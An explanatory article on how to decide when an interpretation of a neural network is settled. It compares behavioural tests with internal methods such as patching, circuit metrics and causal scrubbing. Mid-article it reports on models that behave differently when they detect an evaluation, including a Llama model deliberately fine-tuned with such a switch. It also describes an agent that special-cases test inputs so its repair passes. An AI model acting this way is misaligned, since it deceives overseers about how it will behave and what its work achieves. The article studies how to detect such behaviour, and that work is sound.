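# When to stop explaining a neural network: criteria that combine behavioural tests with internal analysis

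## Two kinds of evidence about a model, and the decision to stop

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples. The developers choose the procedure and the examples, but they write none of the rules that the finished network follows, and nobody can read those rules off the weights at a glance. Interpretability is the study of what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain this through the network's internal computations.

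An explanation of a neural network starts from a target behaviour, which is a pattern in the model's outputs together with the inputs on which the pattern holds. The description must be specific enough for anyone to check it and find where it stops holding, as in "On sentences of this form, the model prefers the name that appears only once." "The model is good at grammar" is too vague. The explanation is then a claim about which internal parts of the network produce the pattern and what each part contributes.

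Evidence for an explanation of a neural network comes from behavioural tests and internal analysis. A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Internal analysis studies the numbers inside the model, either by reading them or by altering them. A researcher with some evidence of each kind must eventually decide whether to keep the explanation, drop it or continue testing, and the field has no settled rule for this decision. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the lack of standard evaluation a persistent challenge and add that researchers often judge a method by how plausible its results look.

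### What is inside a language model

Most of this research concerns language models with the transformer design, which underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes a text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something and adds the result to the list. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update, with some details of scaling left out, as

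$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + f_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the list after layer $l$, $a_l$ is what the layer's attention heads add to it, and $f_l$ is what the layer's MLP adds. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mix of the information at their positions. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately, and several studies have linked MLP layers to the recall of facts. Heads and MLP layers all add to one shared list, so an interpreter can ask what a single head contributed, which is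 a large part of why transformers are well suited to this kind of study.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that a researcher claims carries one meaning. For example, the word "dog" may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A single neuron (one entry in a list of activations) often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features in fixed combinations of many neurons. They often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a longer list with only a few entries active at a time, in the hope that each entry will have a single meaning.

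A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that an interpreter claims is responsible for a target behaviour. In a small example from Rai and colleagues, a model that has read about "Mr Dursley" and then reaches "Mr D" should continue with "urs", the next piece of the name. Two attention heads can do this together. The earlier head marks each position with the token that came just before it. The later head, called an induction head, starts from the final "D", finds the position marked as following a "D", and raises the score of the token there.

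### Reading activations and altering them

To read activations, an interpreter usually trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text. To investigate whether a model registers that a text is in French, for example, the interpreter runs French and non-French passages through the model, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations hold information that separates French from other text. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later step uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. A sufficiently powerful probe may also learn the task on its own, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and its success then reveals little about the model.

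Altering the activations tests more directly what the model uses. In an intervention, the interpreter deliberately changes an internal value and observes the effects downstream. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. For example, if a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", the interpreter can run the prompt again with the output of one attention head set to zero. If the score of "Paris" drops sharply, the head mattered to that completion.

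Zero is a crude replacement because the rest of the model may never have received that value in training, so the drop may come from general disruption. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over many prompts, which is usually less disruptive. But the average can also be a value the component never produces. For example, Rai and colleagues mention activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre.

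Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value that the model computed on another input. The interpreter first runs the prompt about France and stores the activations, then runs the same prompt with Italy in place of France, and the model answers "Rome". In a third run, the interpreter repeats the Italy prompt but replaces one component's value with the one stored from the France run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer. Researchers commonly measure the shift by the gap between the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", because a component that raises both scores equally doesn't change the gap.

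The two directions of the swap show different things. Putting a value from the France run into the Italy run shows how far the component is sufficient to bring back "Paris", while putting a value from the Italy run into the France run shows whether "Paris" depended on the component. Neither result explains what the component computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) criticises earlier work for showing that a component matters but leaving its role unknown.

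### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known attempt to trace a behaviour all the way to the role of each component. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, handles a small piece of grammar. In the example prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, while John is its subject.

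The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher score than the repeated name 99.3% of the time across 100,000 prompts. The gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56, and the team tracked it whenever they altered the model.

A person could get the answer by finding all the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and giving the name that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads implements this procedure. They sort the heads into seven classes.

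| Class of head | Where it acts | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write down its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Signal the repetition by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
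| S-inhibition heads | The end of the prompt | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | The end of the prompt | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The end of the prompt | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | The end of the prompt | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

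The circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other name. The negative name movers work against this result. The team did not know why, but suggested that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads with the largest direct effect on the scores, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. They mainly used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's value only along chosen connections, to separate the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They took the replacement values from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer.

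At each stage the team also looked for evidence of what the new heads do. For the name movers, they calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This supports the label "name mover" better than an ablation alone could, because it is evidence about the head's role as well as its importance.

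The explanation does not cover what the MLP layers after the first one contribute, which is easy to overlook. The team altered only attention heads, except when they removed all of those later MLP layers, and the model could then no longer do the task.

### When to end the inquiry

An interpreter proposes an explanation, tests it, finds a mismatch, revises the explanation and tests it again. Nothing in this process determines when to stop. Researchers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and the number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of components. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets that one could ablate, so Wang and colleagues had to test a sample.

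More tests of a single kind do not solve the problem, because a wrong explanation can pass them. If Mary always comes before John in a set of behavioural test prompts, a model that picks the first name would score as well as one that detects repetition, and no number of correct answers on that set would distinguish them. Internal evidence can also produce false positives. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines three signatures that researchers routinely read as proof that a model uses some piece of information, and finds that each can yield the same number when the model does not use it. One reason is that a component needed to produce any fluent text will affect every measurement that depends on the text. Internal results also come from particular prompts, so behavioural tests on other prompts are needed to learn how widely the explanation applies. Each kind of evidence can expose some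 errors that the other misses, but more than one explanation may still pass both kinds of test.

An inquiry can end too early. Wang and colleagues had already found the name movers when they removed all of them at once to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to discover the backup heads. Ablation and the weights both supported the name movers, but an account that stopped there would have left out the backup heads. An inquiry can also go on indefinitely, because there is always another layer to trace or type of prompt to try, and internal analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time. A stopping rule, an openly stated condition for ending the work, guards against both problems, and it works best when the interpreter sets it before the results come in.

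The inquiry can end with the explanation accepted, rejected or left open. Acceptance covers only the model, inputs and interventions for which the explanation is supposed to hold. For the indirect object circuit, these are GPT-2 small, prompts from the templates, and the team's method of ablating heads. Acceptance does not extend even to GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. A preliminary look by the same team again found a few heads there that directly influenced the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

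An investigation should end in rejection when the explanation fails a test it had to pass and only a different explanation could pass it. The label "name mover" could be rejected this way. *Case Study*, an unsigned online assessment of the circuit, observes that the label would be false if a head in that class turned out to have no preference for copying names.

With an open verdict, the interpreter stops because the available tests or budget cannot separate the remaining explanations. This differs from giving up because the interpreter lists those explanations and the tests that would tell them apart, so that someone else can continue the work. Published examples are hard to find, but *Case Study* comes close. It grades the circuit "causally suggestive", one grade below "mechanistically supported", and lists what is missing. It reports that nobody has systematically checked whether ablating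 the same heads would also damage unrelated tasks, and that the main score has no margin of error. It also mentions that other researchers have found different circuits that do about equally well, but it does not list each one as a candidate, which a full open verdict would require.

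## What behavioural tests can settle and what they cannot

An explanation of a network's internal parts has consequences for the model's outputs, which behavioural tests can check. For example, if GPT-2 small finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one, then reversing the order of the names at the start of the prompt should not change its answer. Behavioural tests require no access to the weights, so outsiders can run them on commercial models with private weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews claims about machine cognition and finds that behavioural evidence dominates for every capability it covers.

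### Designing a test that an explanation could fail

The interpreter first derives a prediction that could turn out wrong. Almost any account of the indirect object task implies that the model will do well on sentences with two names, but far fewer imply that it will prefer the unrepeated name, whichever name comes first.

Next, the interpreter builds inputs that should show the behaviour, and near neighbours that differ from them as little as possible but should not show it. In the prompt about Mary and John, for example, the interpreter can replace the second "John" with "Susan". A model that works by discarding the repeated name then has no repeated name to discard.

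Some of the inputs should also be ones for which rival accounts predict different outputs. Suppose the interpreter wants to test the repeated-name account against two simpler ones. One is that the model gives the first name in the text, and the other is that it avoids the most recent name. Each prompt below ends with "gave a drink to".

| Prompt | Discards the repeated name | Gives the first name | Avoids the latest name |
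|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John | Mary | John | Mary |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Susan | No preference among the three | Mary | Mary or John, but not Susan |

All three accounts agree about the original prompt, so only the other two prompts can distinguish them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. By this standard, the prompt with Susan is a better test than the original, but only against rival accounts that the interpreter has thought of.

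*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) applies the same principle to an intervention. The experimenters replace one piece of information inside a model with its counterpart from another input. The model answers "room" if it ignores the replacement, "kitchen" if it merely passes on the other input's answer, and "hospital" if it combines the new information with its own memory. In a standard swap, the last two answers would be the same. The experimenters also tried the test on small networks built either to relay or to combine, and it told the two kinds apart in all 1,024 cases for every network. Behavioural tests also benefit from being tried on systems with known workings, because a test that misjudges those will not do better on an unknown one.

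The interpreter should set some inputs aside before forming the explanation and use them only at the end. Otherwise the interpreter tends to adjust the explanation a little after each failed prediction, until it fits the test set. Templates with a different sentence structure make better held-back inputs than the old templates with new names, which repeat the pattern that suggested the explanation.

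A failed prediction counts against an explanation only if the explanation is meant to cover that input. For example, GPT-2 small's tokenizer may split a rare name into two tokens, and a wrong answer might then have nothing to do with the circuit.

### Subcircuits that stay tied

In one toy experiment, researchers tried to choose between circuits by their outputs alone, under conditions much easier than those in a language model. They trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every subcircuit, meaning every version that keeps some of the neurons and connections and drops the rest.

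They treated each subcircuit as a closed box and compared its outputs with those of the full network. On their definition, a subcircuit $C$ is observationally faithful to the full model $M$ over a set of inputs $D$ if

$$f_C(x) = f_M(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

where $f_C$ and $f_M$ are the outputs of the subcircuit and the model.

Several subcircuits gave the correct answer on all four possible inputs. Many were true alternatives, in that none contained another. Selecting for the fewest connections did not identify a single subcircuit either, because some had the same number of connections but different wiring.

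The experimenters then enlarged $D$. They first added small amounts of random noise to the inputs, and every candidate began to disagree with the full network on some inputs. The two best candidates remained close, and which one did better depended on the measure. One matched more of the network's final answers, while the other seemed to follow the network's raw scores more closely around the input (0,0).

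Next they stretched the inputs well beyond the training data, for example from (0,1) to (0,10), where the correct answer is still 1. Training had used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 around the four basic inputs, so (0,10) lies about 45 standard deviations from the nearest of them. They still could not tell the two candidates apart with any confidence.

In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the subcircuits differed more, but it was no clearer which was best. One did better under noise and another on the distant inputs. Some subcircuits gave more correct answers under noise than the full network did. Training had fixed this network's behaviour at only four points, and its behaviour elsewhere was largely an accident of the training run.

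The candidate subcircuits stayed tied even though their raw scores differed on many inputs, because the data gave no basis for deciding which differences mattered most. The experimenters could have ranked the candidates by choosing in advance which inputs to count and how closely the scores had to match. That ranking would have shown which subcircuit best predicts the network on the chosen inputs, but a wider range of inputs might have reversed the order.

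The experimenters consider their findings suggestive. They used toy networks, and for each set of neurons they compared only the version with the most connections. Still, they knew the correct function and could examine every candidate, which nobody can do for a large language model.

### What finite testing cannot establish

The XOR experiment does not show whether better-chosen inputs would have broken the tie. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues more generally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a given set of behavioural tests cannot break some ties, however much data the tests produce. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a model follows the intended rules in all situations, but the argument applies to any claim about a model's behaviour beyond the tested inputs.

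A history $h$ is a sequence of inputs and responses. An evaluation regime $E$, such as a benchmark, lets the evaluator observe a finite set of histories, $\mathcal{H}_E$. A hypothesis $\theta$ gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ that the model responds with $a$ after any possible history $h$, including untested ones, given side information $z$.

The side information may hint at whether a test is under way. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its responses depend on such information. This definition is broader than the term's ordinary meaning, since it also includes a model that makes errors only because of a benchmark's formatting.

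A hypothesis is verifiable under $E$ if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything that the evaluator could observe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which the model's responses depend on $z$.
- Two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree on all the tested histories and disagree on some untested ones.

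So the evaluator cannot distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$ using any rule based on outputs. The probability of a tested history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over $z$. The evaluator's protocol is the same under both hypotheses, and the response probabilities are the same by assumption. Each possible dataset therefore has the same probability under $\theta$ and $\theta'$.

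The conclusion nearly restates the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on every tested history, tests on those histories cannot separate them, whether or not the model has side information. But side information can make additional testing less useful. If a model responds to some recognisable mark of a test, the two hypotheses will also agree on further tests with the same mark.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails were present in all the test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. One version of the agent always avoided the lava, while a second took a risky shortcut when it saw too few guardrails. Across 100,000 episodes per condition, the two versions failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time in testing. In deployment, the first version failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

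He also built such a switch into a language model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to output a refusal label when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and a compliance label when they announced deployment. On new user prompts, the model chose the trained label every time. But the switch depended heavily on the exact wording of the announcements. When he paraphrased them, the model chose the trained label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label.

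Santos-Grueiro uses this to answer the objection that training favours simple solutions and would not produce a switch. But he trained the switch on purpose, with about 1,500 examples. The model shows that a switch is possible and easy to install, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. His paraphrases also show that a behavioural test can expose a crude switch if the evaluator varies the right cue.

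A further result limits how far behaviour in tests and behaviour in deployment can differ. If the two settings are equally likely,

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of responses, and $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the information available to the model, $Z$, reveals about which setting, $R$, it is in. If $I(Z;R)$ is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A cue that fully reveals the setting carries about 0.69 nats, and the bound then allows any difference. Evaluators can therefore learn more from behaviour by making tests hard to distinguish from normal use, but they would need to estimate $I(Z;R)$ to apply the bound.

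Behavioural tests are still useful, as Santos-Grueiro stresses. They can find failures and measure performance on the kinds of input they cover. The theorem also does not imply that a model that passes is deceptive. He suggests recording activations along with outputs, since two hypotheses that predict the same response to every test might still predict different activations. He does not claim that current interpretability tools can reliably detect the difference. Internal tests can also be consistent with several explanations.

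### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede draw nearly the opposite lesson from the difficulty of interpreting models. They think researchers who look inside a model for beliefs, desires and intentions often start at the wrong level. These researchers list the features a belief should have, find an internal state with those features, and conclude that the model has beliefs. On one such list, beliefs are generally true, are consistent with each other, occur across many subjects and guide what the model does. Researchers usually look for such a state with a probe that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones.

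The argument against relying on this method has five steps:

1. To show that an internal state is a belief, researchers must rule out other states that resemble beliefs.
2. Acceptance is one of these. As the philosopher Michael Bratman described it, to accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it.
3. Accepted claims also influence outputs, can occur across subjects and must fit together to some degree. An internal state may therefore satisfy the list whether it is a belief or an acceptance.
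4. The two differ in how they vary. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances can change with the practical stakes.
5. Current probes are too coarse to pick up this difference, so researchers need to observe the model in contexts that vary the evidence and the stakes.

Suppose a model treats "this mushroom is poisonous" as true when a user plans to eat the mushroom. A researcher then keeps the evidence the same but asks the question as part of a harmless quiz. If the model now treats the statement as doubtful, it may have accepted it earlier only because a mistake would have been dangerous. If it gives up the statement only when the evidence changes, belief is the better description. A probe that classifies the statement as true in the first conversation cannot distinguish these two cases.

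The claim about probes is the weakest part of the argument. A researcher could run a probe in both conversations and see whether its reading changes with the stakes. Friedman and Duede do not rule this out, but say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself. Their argument therefore supports varying the context much more strongly than it supports relying on behavioural tests alone. The behavioural difference could also have another explanation. The model might give a firmer answer to the hungry user because safety advice in its training data uses firm language, in which case the difference would not be evidence about belief or acceptance.

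Friedman and Duede also argue that behaviour shows researchers what to look for inside. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues about weakly electric fish, which change their electrical signals when they meet so as not to interfere with one another. Scientists first mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

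For language models, the relevant environment is the conversation. An experimenter can vary the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. Friedman and Duede describe a study by Geng and colleagues that varied the earlier conversation. The models answered questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and chose between disposable and reusable utensils. When they repeated these tasks after debating or reading about the subject, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. A developer who wants to know how a long conversation affects a model can use this result without deciding whether the model believes anything.

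Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make a related argument about AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions to reach a goal. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they object to judging agents only by whether they succeed. In one of their examples, two agents repair a program, and both repairs pass all the tests provided. One agent has written special answers for the cases in the tests, while the other has fixed the underlying fault. A record of each agent's edits would reveal the difference, and so would new test cases.

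They express the problem in terms of identification. Let $M(\pi)$ be the success score of an agent's policy $\pi$, which is its way of choosing actions, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be a property that matters to the evaluator, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two policies have

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

A good behavioural test adds a measurement $B$, taken from the agent's sequence of actions, that differs whenever the property differs. Finding such a measurement may require altering the environment. Cherep, Singh and colleagues built a system that changes web pages before a shopping agent sees them, for example by altering a price or a rating. The agents were far more sensitive to these changes than human shoppers were.

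### From behaviour to mechanism

Both proposals face the objection that a finite set of observed behaviours does not determine the mechanism that produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies this objection to claims that a model has human-like abilities, because very different systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Its framework includes building such systems to provide a working example of the rival explanation. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) also warns that a model and a person may produce similar outputs through different computations.

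Cherep and colleagues can answer only part of the objection. Their formula treats strategy as a property of the policy. Two mechanisms that choose the same actions in every situation implement the same policy and so have the same $\phi$, which means no measurement of this kind could separate them. The formula also describes what $B$ should achieve but doesn't guarantee that a finite set of observations can achieve it. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to explain a circuit, but a less serious one for someone choosing between the two software repairs. Cherep and colleagues want behavioural tests to identify patterns that interpretability researchers can trace inside the model.

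Friedman and Duede respond by limiting their conclusions. They accept that behaviour in one context need not carry over to another, and they think caution is worth the slow progress. This protects their conclusions from Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because they make no claims about untested contexts. It also means that their method cannot establish claims about mechanism. They would reply that questions about trust and deployment often do not require such claims.

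That reply has limits, because an internal difference that does not show in a model's current outputs can matter later. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that language models can pass standard behavioural tests for privacy, honesty and resistance to misuse, then become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. A developer who plans to keep training a model therefore has a practical reason to care about internal differences before they affect its behaviour.

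We can learn more from behaviour if we assume more about the agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on a world model, an internal representation of how its environment works. They use its past behaviour to derive limits on what it could do in new environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an approximate world model from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent. The approximation improves as the agent performs better or can reach more complex goals.

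These results are consistent with Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which depends on allowing a wide range of hypotheses. He accepts that an evaluator who could rule out enough of them in advance might identify the right one from behaviour. But even a perfectly recovered world model would not reveal the mechanism, since it describes what information the agent's choices reflect, not which components store or use it. Similarly, the right prompts could refute the claim that GPT-2 small simply gives the first name, but no set of prompts could show that the 26 heads in the proposed circuit produce its answers.

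Behaviour matters even when an investigation relies mainly on internal evidence. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence of a dangerous model must rest at least partly on behaviour to persuade the people who have to act on it. Internal evidence could still play a large part. For example, Redwood Research thinks it could be enough for researchers to read a model's internal reasoning and find it malign, provided that the malign parts also predicted what the model did.

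## What internal tests measure: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 attention heads in their circuit produce GPT-2 small's answers by disabling the others and checking whether the circuit could still do the task (faithfulness). They also looked for heads that the circuit lacked (completeness) and heads that it did not need (minimality). These three measures are a common starting point for internal tests, but later researchers have found problems with each.

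### Three measures of a circuit

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference between the two names. To calculate $F(C)$, the team replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name it is. The circuit includes each of its heads only at the positions where that head has a claimed role, so the team also replaced the head's output at all other positions.

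A circuit is faithful if it scores about as well as the full model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit differed from it by 0.46, which means that it kept 87% of the score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out something important. Suppose a model has two redundant paths, A and B, and answers correctly if either is active, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A circuit that contains only path A also scores 1, so it looks perfectly faithful. If the interpreter removes path A from both, the model still scores 1 because it has path B, but the circuit scores 0.

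| What the interpreter removes | Score of the full model | Score of the circuit with path A only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Path A | 1 | 0 |

Circuit completeness extends this comparison to every set of components that one could remove. Writing $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without the set $K$, a circuit is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

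In the example, the gap is 1 when $K$ is path A. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small play a similar role to path B (an instance of self-repair).

Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including components that do nothing. The simplest test would remove one component and look for a change in the score. But in a circuit with both paths, removing either one changes nothing, and the interpreter would wrongly discard both. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the interpreter to remove some other set first. A circuit is minimal if, for every component $v$ in $C$, there is a set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ such that

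$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

With path B already gone, removing path A takes the score from 1 to 0, so path A belongs in the circuit.

The indirect object circuit did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tested random sets $K$, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search built step by step to maximise the gap. The gaps were small for the random sets and the classes, but the greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain most of them. On minimality, every component changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's value once a suitable set was removed, which is a low bar.

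The team also tested a simpler circuit that had no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, against 0.46 for their own circuit, so it would have looked better on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole classes showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but under the greedy search the two circuits had similarly large gaps. The larger circuit would therefore have passed a stopping rule that required small gaps for random sets, but neither circuit would have passed one that required small gaps under the greedy search.

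### Problems with the definitions

Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, criticised these definitions in an online post. If $K$ is empty, the completeness condition becomes the faithfulness condition, so an unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete. An interpreter therefore cannot tell from a bad completeness score whether the circuit lacks a backup or simply performs badly. Reporting the gap for empty $K$ alongside the gaps for other choices of $K$ would help to separate the two cases.

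They also describe a small model in which component A does the whole task. Two other components always output +1 and −1 respectively, so they cancel out. A circuit with A and the +1 component scores 0 and counts as incomplete, because nothing cancels the +1. Adding the −1 component would make the circuit complete, but so would removing the +1 component, which is strange because completeness is meant to measure whether something is missing.

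The same model shows a problem with testing minimality by removing one component at a time. The circuit with all three components counts as minimal because removing either constant ruins the output, even though A alone works just as well. If the interpreter treats the two constants as a single component, removing it changes nothing, and the circuit no longer counts as minimal. The result depends on how finely the interpreter divides the model. Niels and Iván suggest testing the removal of every group of components instead of each component alone.

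This example relies on zero ablation. Mean ablation would leave the two constants at their usual values, so the problem would disappear. The overlap between completeness and faithfulness does not depend on the type of ablation.

A circuit can be complete only if it includes every backup, even one that contributes little while the model is intact. Niels and Iván consider whether to include such backups in an explanation to be a design decision, with arguments on both sides. Someone who wants to predict how the intact model behaves could reasonably leave them out, but someone who plans to remove a behaviour by ablation needs to know about them.

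### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality evaluate a list of components but don't test claims about what those components compute. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels of the name mover heads and the duplicate token heads, all three scores would have been the same. In other tests, researchers use the claimed roles to predict which interventions will leave the model's behaviour unchanged and which will alter it in a particular way.

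In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of this kind. A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the model's actual computations, a simpler graph of what the interpreter thinks they achieve, and a correspondence between the two. The test swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference.

For example, suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The interpreter's hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does nothing relevant. One round of the test could go as follows:

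1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
2. Since only the answer should matter at D, draw another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one whose second number is also 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 6). For C, draw any input.
4. Apply the same rule one step further back. A should depend only on the first number, so give it the 4 together with second and third numbers from an unrelated input. Do the same for B with its second number.
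5. Compute D from these mixed activations and compare the model's output with the right answer for the reference input.

The researcher repeats this many times and takes the average. If $f$ measures the behaviour on an input drawn from the dataset $D$, a good hypothesis should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

where the left side is the average over the mixed runs and the right side is the average for the untouched model. Redwood Research often expresses the result as a percentage. If $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, then

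$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. They used this scale for a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In their hypothesis, three heads pass information to the output. Two of them compare the number of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks the nesting. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it included only the details of how the comparison works, 84% with only the details of the nesting check, and 72% with both.

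The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, and each swap can lower the score. An interpreter can therefore raise the score by claiming less. This makes the team's other result, on induction heads in a two-layer model, harder to interpret. A simple account of these heads recovered 35% of performance, and a revised one recovered 86%. Among other corrections, the revision let a head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, but it also let information travel along more paths. A stopping rule that requires, say, 85% must also specify how detailed the explanation has to be.

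Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well because it omits components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented that they had thought they knew how to interpret the scores but were quite confused about them.

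### Interchange intervention accuracy

A good causal scrubbing score means that the swaps an explanation allows barely reduce the model's performance. Researchers can also make a swap that should change the model's answer, and check that the new answer is the one the explanation predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) develops the theory behind this approach, which treats an explanation as a simplified causal model of the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the approach to test claims about where a network stores a particular variable.

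One of their hypotheses is that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, as children learn to do. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a base input, 17 + 25, and a second input, 30 + 47. The carry is 1 in the base sum and 0 in the second.
2. In the hypothesised algorithm, run the base sum with the carry set to 0. The answer becomes 32 instead of 42.
3. In the network, run the base sum but replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from the run on 30 + 47.
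4. Count a match if the network also answers 32.

If the network still answers 42, the swapped features did not control the carry. If it answers 77, they probably held the whole answer to the second sum. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of input pairs that match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[ H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b) \right]$$

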